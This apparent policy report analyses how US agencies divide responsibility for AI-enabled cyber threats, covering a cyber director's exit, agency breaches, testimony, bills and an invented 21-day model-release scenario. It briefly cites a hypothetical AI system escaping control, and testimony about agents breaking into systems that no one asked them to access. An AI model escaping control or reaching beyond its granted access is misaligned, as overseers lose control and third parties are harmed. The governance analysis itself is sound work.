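- A person close to Cairncross told Politico that "he resigned", according to Outlook India's *How Sean Cairncross Fell Out Of Favour With The Trump*.
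- Axios first described an amicable departure, in which Cairncross wanted to go before the incoming Democratic Senate made it harder to confirm a successor (IBTimes UK's *Who Is Sean Cairncross?* (2026)).
- Reuters reported that the administration had fired him following the outages, as relayed in Engadget's *The Trump administration has replaced its cybersecurity chief*.

Trump's statement is the only on-the-record explanation from anyone who took part in the decision. It makes a purely voluntary exit unlikely, although Cairncross could have offered to resign once he knew he had lost support.

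The outages probably affected the timing of the decision to replace Cairncross more than the decision itself. CBS News reported that Miller had wanted him gone for some time, and a White House official said Miller began looking for a replacement in his first week as chief of staff. There is no verified evidence that Cairncross's decisions caused any outage. His lack of technical background was already known, because he had acknowledged it in writing to the Senate, which confirmed him 59 to 35 in August 2025.

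Four people familiar with his time in office were critical of it, and people around him thought his work on the June executive order had exposed gaps in his understanding of cybersecurity. But he released a national cyber strategy in March and oversaw free security services for water utilities in Texas. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that staff from both parties, speaking at a security conference in the spring, were still waiting for the plan to carry out the strategy.

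Kirsten Davies has the technical experience that critics found lacking. She had been the Pentagon's chief information officer since December 2025 and had earlier run security at Unilever, according to Hindustan Times' *Kirsten Davies set to replace Sean Cairncross as national cyber director*. The first reports said she would immediately become acting director, but by the end of November Jay Clayton held that role and Davies was waiting for Senate confirmation. Companies that had negotiated with Cairncross since April had to work out whom to contact during the same weeks as the outages and the cryptography warning.

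Other offices and companies cannot plan around a personal relationship that may end without notice. Still, replacing a director quickly may make sense when the president has stopped listening, because other offices soon notice and ignore the director too. Personal access can also save time, as it did when Bessent gathered the heads of the big banks on the day of the Mythos announcement.

### The breaches of federal agencies

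In late November, several bodies that help coordinate national defences disclosed intrusions or appeared in press reports about them. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious payments, said on 24 November that an unauthorised party had gained access to some of its systems. The same day, news emerged of a breach of a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) use to analyse publicly available information.

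On 4 December the New York Times reported, citing US officials, that hackers linked to China were suspected of using ARTEX in breaches of several agencies. ARTEX is the automated attack framework the FBI had warned about on 13 November. The table shows the evidence that was public in early December, mostly from Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* and IBTimes UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* (2026).

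| System | What officials say | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| FinCEN | Access to a "limited subset" of systems; nothing on whether data was stolen | None reported |
| CIA and ODNI analysis system | ODNI: no disruption to "critical capabilities or classified systems" | Unnamed officials suspect ARTEX |
| FBI's National Crime Information Center | The FBI declined to comment | Unnamed officials suspect ARTEX |
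| Agriculture Department systems | No immediate response | Unnamed officials suspect ARTEX |

No agency has confirmed on the record that AI played a part in any of these breaches. The FBI confirmed in its alert that attackers elsewhere had used ARTEX, and that some had gained privileged access in under three hours, but it did not mention the federal breaches or China. Microsoft found that a China-aligned group had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations, but that does not show that this group broke into the agencies. China denies involvement.

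The outages earlier that month are a separate matter, and only the NSA's has a confirmed link to AI, through the flaw the agency was patching. Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that a misconfigured router had caused the air traffic failure.

The breaches are fairly weak evidence that coordinating bodies cannot protect themselves. Large organisations often suffer intrusions, and the intelligence system held unclassified information. A better test would be how quickly an agency detects an intruder and how much the intruder can reach. FinCEN has not said how its intruder got in or how long the access lasted, according to CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*. FinCEN's relief for late filings covers deadlines from 18 November, which suggests the disruption began about six days before the public notice.

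FinCEN took systems offline as a precaution but kept its filing website running, and it gave affected institutions until 30 December to file. A source told CyberScoop that the FBI, CISA and outside specialists were investigating, so two agencies that warn others about intrusions were also dealing with one inside the government.

The greater damage may be to trust in Treasury, which houses both FinCEN and Gold Eagle and asks companies for details of unpatched flaws. FinCEN and Gold Eagle use different systems, and Carnegie Mellon's institute helped build Gold Eagle's reporting platform, so a breach at one is weak evidence about the security of the other. A bank's lawyers may still hesitate to share those details. Representative Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, said that the agency that catches financial criminals had become "the victim of one".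 At the same hearing, the heads of three bank and credit union regulators, and Bowman for the Fed, assured members that their own systems were well protected.

### The testimony of 2 December

On the day of the cryptography warning, the House Oversight subcommittees on cybersecurity and on economic growth and regulation held a joint hearing on AI-enabled cyber incidents (House Oversight Committee hearing notice, *Defend, Detect, Disclose*, 2026). The witnesses disagreed mainly about whether the government lacks powers or fails to use those it has.

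Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it lacks them. He asked Congress to require developers to test their most powerful models for dangerous cyber skills before release, report serious incidents to federal regulators, and give independent evaluators enough access to check the safeguards.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, asked Congress to use existing laws. The commission can already investigate poor data security and deceptive practices. He rejected the idea that AI agents had simply gone rogue, because in each test "people designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials" and supervised the runs. He would support a clearly defined duty to take reasonable steps against grave risks if existing law gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophe.

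Johnson points out that existing law is hard to rely on because the main federal hacking statute makes unauthorised access a crime only if someone intended it, and in many of the recent cases nobody had asked the agent to break in. Chilson's approach avoids that problem where the commission can act without proving a crime. But the commission would usually investigate after the harm, so its powers would do more to deter carelessness than to speed up the first response.

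Leiserson called for more incident reporting and for the government to help organisations that cannot defend themselves. He urged Congress to "shore up our institutions" before a "coming storm" (Leiserson (2026), in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*). Rubin said that too few organisations had adopted AI for defence.

Burlison wanted to know where current laws fall short before writing new ones. He doubted that a rule that takes years to make would still fit the technology when it was finished. The table of delays supports his doubt if its last row is even roughly right. However, his argument is stronger against detailed technical requirements than against a simple duty to report, which needs little revision when models improve.

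### The case for slower decisions

Some of the delay is deliberate. When several offices have to agree, one of them may notice that the evidence is weak or that the remedy is dangerous. The delay also lets a company object before an order takes effect.

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to take them down, according to Hindustan Times. Defenders lost access along with everyone else. The Commerce Department may have had good reasons, but it has never explained them.

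Dispersed powers also limit the damage from a mistake. CISA's patching deadlines bind civilian agencies but not banks, so a bank can test a patch for longer if its systems need it. If one office set a three-day deadline for the whole economy, a faulty patch would cause problems everywhere in the same week.

Both arguments support checks, but not three months of them. Suppose that 20 of every 100 proposed emergency orders are mistakes, and that each office reviewing them takes two days and catches half of the mistakes that reach it. Three offices reviewing in turn would take six days and leave only two or three mistakes. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, models improve by about 3% in those six days. Real offices would catch fewer mistakes, because they share the same information and would miss some of the same ones. Even so, the first few days of review would probably catch far more mistakes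 than the tenth week.

Delay also prevents overreaction, but only if someone uses the time to examine the evidence. In the spring of 2026, officials spent much of that time deciding how to word an order and which office should lead.

Dividing decisions among many offices does not always make the overall response more cautious. If CISA, a bank regulator and a software maker each ask a bank for an urgent repair in the same week, each request may be reasonable, but the bank has to make all the changes at once. None of the three knows about all the requests unless the bank tells them, and the bank may be reluctant to admit to its regulator that it cannot keep up.

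## How could responsibility be divided better?

If three agencies ask the same bank for urgent repairs in one week, someone in government should know about all three requests and be able to decide which comes first. That job could go to the national cyber director, the department closest to the exposed industry, an intelligence agency, or a permanent team drawn from several agencies.

### A cyber director with primary responsibility

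Frazier takes the US Trade Representative as his model. The State Department led trade negotiations through the 1950s. Congress wanted foreign policy to have less influence on trade, so in 1962 it put a separate negotiator in the president's office. By the end of the 1970s it had given that official "primary responsibility" for developing trade policy and coordinating how agencies carry it out.

Frazier wants Congress to amend the national cyber director's statute in the same way. The director would have primary responsibility within the president's office for cyber strategy and "lead responsibility" for responding to emerging cyber risks. The director's office, ONCD, could also make sure agencies' regulations don't contradict one another, and it would have more authority over cyber spending.

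CSC 2.0 proposes a quicker route, an executive order that would let the office convene civilian agencies, review their cyber budgets and lead the work of reconciling their rules. The order would not need a vote in Congress, but any president could revoke it. In *5 Urgent Tasks for the New National Cyber Director* (2025), published by the Washington think tank FDD, Mark Montgomery and Annie Fixler also propose rewriting the 2016 directive on cyber incidents. The director would head a regular response group, and CISA would become the "cyber incident 911". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy suggests that one senior official work for both ONCD and the National Security Council, so that the two staffs collaborate better.

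The comparison with trade is imperfect because the trade representative personally conducts the negotiations, whereas the cyber director would still depend on CISA, the NSA and private companies for most of the work. Montgomery and Fixler, who campaigned for the office's creation, concede that it has not met expectations, partly because of disputes over authority with the National Security Council. Even if a statute put the director in charge, the president could still disregard the director's advice.

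### The department closest to the danger

The law already requires each critical sector's lead department to help companies understand and reduce cyber risks. The government could go further and put that department in charge of the whole response when a new capability mainly threatens its sector. This design seems to have few public advocates, though Bessent's role in the spring of 2026 came close to it. The president could put a department in charge by directive, but only Congress could give Treasury power over the companies that write banks' software.

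Treasury has close ties to the banks, but other departments are less well prepared. FDD reports that some work very well with industry but many do not, and that few have enough money for the task.

Responsibility for some flaws is also split between two departments. Treasury leads for banks, but the Department of Homeland Security leads for information technology, the sector that makes the banks' software. The SECURE IT Act, one of the House bills that ExecutiveGov describes, would write Homeland Security's role into law, making this division more permanent.

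### An intelligence or national security lead

The arrangement in December 2026 is closest to this design, with Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton in charge of both the Super Intelligence Force and ONCD. The president set this up on his own authority. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the Force's work can continue beyond its 120 days or pass to a government agency, so it could become permanent.

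A House bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before first release and after substantial changes. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the bill, the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible extension of 30 more, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

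Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Intelligence agencies can also tell whether a hostile state already has the same capability. But most people who install patches have no clearance, and the NSA may want to leave some flaws unpatched.

### A standing joint cell

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed an early version of a joint cell. Their AI emergency unit would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate with other departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency. They worked from three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system that escapes control, the theft of a powerful model, and a public model that helps someone build a biological weapon. In the first, they recommend that within 48 hours the government halt the model's development, secure its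 weights and convene experts. A unit of analysts could recommend a halt but would not by itself have the legal powers to impose one.

The president could create the cell by order and staff it with people on loan from other agencies, which would keep paying them and could call them back. Congress would have to act to give the cell a secure budget.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced the closure of the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, the part of her office that brought together intelligence on cyber threats. But CSC 2.0 reports that a joint task force on cyber investigations, with staff from more than 30 agencies, was still operating that autumn.

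### Twenty-one days to release

An invented case shows how the designs differ. On day 1, a developer finds that its unreleased model completes a long network attack in seven of ten attempts. The model has also found a serious flaw in payment software that many banks, shops and hospitals use. The developer plans to release the model on day 21.

Suppose the software's maker needs nine days to write a patch, and operators then need 18 days to test and install it. If the maker learns of the flaw on day 1, operators finish the repair on day 28, a week after the release. Each day's delay in telling the maker delays the repair by a day. This schedule is optimistic, since the PHP repair took ten weeks.

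In the tables, each lead office is assumed to have the responsibility set out in its design, but the developer can still refuse to delay. The urgent decision on day 1 is whether to tell the software's maker.

| Lead, day 1 | Who hears | Who decides | Who can spend | NEC's estimate of harm | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONCD | Director, then CISA, NSA and Treasury | Director | CISA, on technical help | Not started | Agencies doubt that the president backs the director, and wait |
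| Treasury | Its cyber office, then bank regulators | Treasury secretary | Treasury, from existing funds | Not started | Officials treat a general capability as a banking problem |
| Intelligence | NSA and the intelligence director | Intelligence director | NSA, on more tests | Not started | Classification keeps the flaw from its maker |
| Joint cell | Duty analyst and all member agencies | Head of the cell, for steps agreed beforehand | The cell, on tests | NEC's contact hears | Analyst lacks the rank to reach a cabinet secretary |

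By day 3, government testers have repeated the attack and confirmed the flaw. The lead office now has to decide which operators to tell. Operators who are told could start preparing staff and backups, but the news might leak.

| Lead, day 3 | Who hears | Who decides | Who can spend | NEC's estimate of harm | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONCD | Large operators, through CISA and Treasury | Director, after a meeting | CISA and Treasury | Starts at the director's request | The meeting ends without agreement |
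| Treasury | Banks and payment companies | Treasury secretary | Treasury | Treasury may use its own economists instead | Hospitals and shops hear late |
| Intelligence | Executives with clearances | Intelligence director | NSA and FBI, on looking for attackers | Only cleared staff can help | Executives may not brief their engineers |
| Joint cell | Contacts chosen beforehand | Head of the cell, or agency deputies if they disagree | The cell and its member agencies | Starts through the NEC's contact | Agencies call their staff back |

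On day 10 the patch is ready, and the government has to consider the missing week. The NEC's estimate matters most here. Suppose a national payment failure would cost $5 billion. An untested patch has a 2% chance of causing one, compared with 0.5% for a tested patch. Releasing the model a week before the repair is finished adds a 3% chance that attackers cause one. A week's delay would cost the developer and its customers $40 million.

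| Option | Expected loss from payment failure | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on day 21 and install the patch untested | $100 million | None | $100 million |
| Release on day 21 and finish testing on day 28 | $175 million | None | $175 million |
| Release on day 28, after testing | $25 million | $40 million | $65 million |

Delay has the lowest total cost here. But if the chance of an attack were 0.3% instead of 3%, releasing on time and finishing the tests would cost $40 million and be the best choice. The security agencies have to supply the probabilities and the NEC has to supply the costs, so neither can make this comparison alone.

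| Lead, day 10 | Who hears | Who decides | Who can spend | NEC's estimate of harm | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONCD | President | Director requests a delay; developer decides | CISA and Treasury | Part of the director's advice | Developer refuses, and the president does not support the director |
| Treasury | White House and other departments | Secretary requests a delay; developer decides | Each department, for its own sector | Enters if someone disputes Treasury's figures | Banks' interests count for too much |
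| Intelligence | President, in a classified briefing | Intelligence director requests a delay; developer decides | NSA on tests, CISA on help | Arrives after the security assessment | Costs to ordinary businesses count for too little |
| Joint cell | Heads of the member agencies | They or the president request a delay; developer decides | Each agency, for its own part | Ready, with the cell's probabilities | Nobody in the cell can settle a dispute |

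Suppose the developer agrees to wait until day 28. On day 21, reporters ask why the model is late. The government has to explain the delay without showing attackers where to look.

| Lead, day 21 | Who hears | Who decides | Who can spend | NEC's estimate of harm | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONCD | Public, through one statement | Director, with White House approval | CISA, on help for small operators | Updated in case testing runs late | Political staff soften the warning |
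| Treasury | Bank customers first | Secretary, with bank regulators | Treasury; the Federal Reserve can lend to banks | Covers effects outside finance | Fear of a bank run delays the warning |
| Intelligence | Cleared contacts; the public gets a short notice | Intelligence director and White House | Each agency, on its own networks | Little or no use | Rumours replace the missing details |
| Joint cell | Public, through CISA | Agency heads, using the cell's draft | CISA, on help for small operators | Updated in case testing runs late | Agencies publish different versions |

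The joint cell does best in the first three days, because every agency gets the news at the same time and the first steps need no negotiation. It is weakest on day 10, when somebody with the president's confidence has to recommend one option. Putting the cell under the national cyber director would keep the fast start and provide someone to make that recommendation, as long as the president trusted the director. Treasury would be a good lead if the flaw were the only problem, but the model could also attack power companies and ministries. The case for an intelligence lead would be much stronger if a hostile state were already using the flaw.

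### Measures that fit any design

Wasil and colleagues recommend fixing in advance the "triggers" that start an emergency plan. Two thresholds would work better than one. Reaching the lower threshold would lead to easy steps such as repeating the test, and reaching the higher one would lead to a request for delay. A model with a true success rate of 50% will succeed in at least three of ten attempts about 95% of the time, but in at least five only 62% of the time, so a single threshold of five would often miss it. A model with a true success rate of 10% would reach three only about 7% of the time, so the lower threshold would cause few false alarms. However, people can set thresholds only for dangers they have thought of. A cyber-range score would not have revealed the cryptographic weaknesses, so officials also need the power to start the plan on their own judgement.

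Developers need to know which official is on call. In October the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Wasil and colleagues want a hotline, also open to worried employees, staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. It might receive only a few calls a year, and staffing it would tie up scarce specialists. An existing round-the-clock centre could answer the calls and pass serious ones to an expert at home.

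The official on call should also be free to act before consulting everyone. The Justice Department's AI task force already has a similar rule, described in ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it at the start of an investigation and before they file charges, but they can skip this if there is an imminent threat to public safety or they might lose evidence. A similar exception would let CISA call the software's maker on day 1 and inform other agencies afterwards.

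Contacts with security clearances at developers and operators would save time on day 3. The intelligence centre that Gabbard closed had given infrastructure operators monthly classified briefings. The administration had also abolished an advisory council that gave companies legal cover for talks with the government. CSC 2.0 found in 2025 that operators had since pulled back because they feared their data would become public. For developers, Wasil and colleagues suggest regular, perhaps monthly, interviews with researchers at the three to five leading companies. Such contacts favour large companies, because a small water utility can rarely spare an employee to get a clearance and attend briefings.

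Exercises would test whether these arrangements work. Montgomery and Fixler want ONCD to rehearse how the economy would keep running after a worst-case cyberattack. A drill for a sudden jump in AI capability could begin with a test score arriving late on a Friday and require the NEC to produce a rough estimate by Monday. However, drills take staff away from real repairs, and participants learn little if they know the script in advance.

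If Congress gave someone the power to delay a release, that power could expire after seven days unless the president renewed it and published a reason. In the scenario, seven days would be just long enough to finish testing. By contrast, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that when the Commerce Department lifted the June export controls on Anthropic's models, it said it "reserves the right to reevaluate". A fixed limit can still run out before the repair is finished, and presidents may renew emergency powers out of habit.

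After a major cyber incident, an independent body should investigate what went wrong. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created under President Biden, did this until the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. Two bills would create successors. Senator Ed Markey's board would have five members and the power to subpoena evidence, and it would publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that AI companies do most of the investigating themselves, which critics see as a conflict of interest.

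The other bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would put a board inside CISA. The board could not enforce rules or assign legal liability, and a majority of its members would have to vote to open a review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Witnesses might speak more openly to a board that cannot hold them liable, but this one would sometimes have to review CISA itself. Markey's board could also study near misses and failures of coordination, so it could learn from the 21-day case even if no payment ever failed. Its main drawback is that companies may volunteer less to investigators who can compel evidence and publish it.

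### Bills before Congress

None of the bills in the table makes one office responsible for the whole response. They would add money, reports, tests or reviews.

| Bill | Main provision | Would it apply to the 21-day case? | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Gives CAISI a statute | Indirectly, through better testing | Introduced 26 February |
| House bill on CAISI | Gives CAISI a statute and authorises funding | Indirectly, through better testing | Cleared committee 25 June |
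| House bill on dangerous capabilities | Requires developers to report them | Probably | Introduced 25 June |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Requires audits, risk plans and incident reports | Perhaps not to the test result, since no incident has occurred | Under revision in November |
| Markey's review board (Senate) | Investigates incidents and near misses | Yes, afterwards | Introduced in September |
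| American AI Security Act (House) | Requires NSA review before release | Yes, if the model is covered | Introduced 10 November |
| ROOT CAUSE Act (House) | Puts a review board inside CISA | Only if a major incident follows | Introduced 18 November |

Funding for CAISI could make a large difference. A draft House package would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law. The House committee vote reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) shows some support for a permanent centre. But a Senate committee approved an earlier version of the Senate bill in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards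 Center*, and CAISI still has no statute establishing it.

The bill described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) fits day 1 best because it covers capabilities. The FRONTIER Act scales its duties to developer size and focuses on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, a 30-day NSA review that began on day 1 could run until about day 31. That would leave time to finish the repair, but it would also delay releases when no extra time was needed.

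Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will then control both chambers. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the package's bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, although one sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a December vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has been revising the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and may go ahead without him.

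Congress also has a coordination problem. As a single bill, the package would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel on AI because it would take work away from them. More than two dozen House members have formed a caucus that plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction, but it cannot compel anyone to testify.

### The case for staying informal

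David Sacks argued in May that AI companies were already cooperating, and Clayton seems to prefer a similar approach. According to Hindustan Times, he told the Wall Street Journal that he expects "mechanisms developed in dialogue, just like there are in other industries". Officials told the paper that the Force would leave most risk management to industry.

In the 21-day case, a developer could call the software's maker and the Treasury secretary within an hour, without working out which office leads. Reorganising the government would also take up the time of the few specialists who understand the problem. And Congress might write a procedure for the models of 2026 that no longer fits those of 2028.

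But Clayton's comparison with financial regulators weakens his argument. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that he pointed to the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which worked out risk models with financial firms. Congress gave both agencies the power to penalise those firms, while the Force has no comparable power over AI companies. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports, though, that the Force's charter raises the question of whether laboratories should have a legal duty to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards.

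Developers do not always benefit from improvised decisions either. After the export controls in June, members of both parties questioned the legal basis, and a legal technology company sued. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, want more formal safeguards. In October they asked the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). A month later they wrote to Clayton that the country cannot "rely on individual companies to solve a problem that spans the entire digital economy" (quoted in *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences*, 2026).

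Informal contact is least reliable when the developer is new and knows nobody in Washington, or when the official it knows has just left. Publishing a telephone number and requiring officials to tell a software maker about a confirmed flaw within a day would solve much of this problem. The president could order both without a new law.
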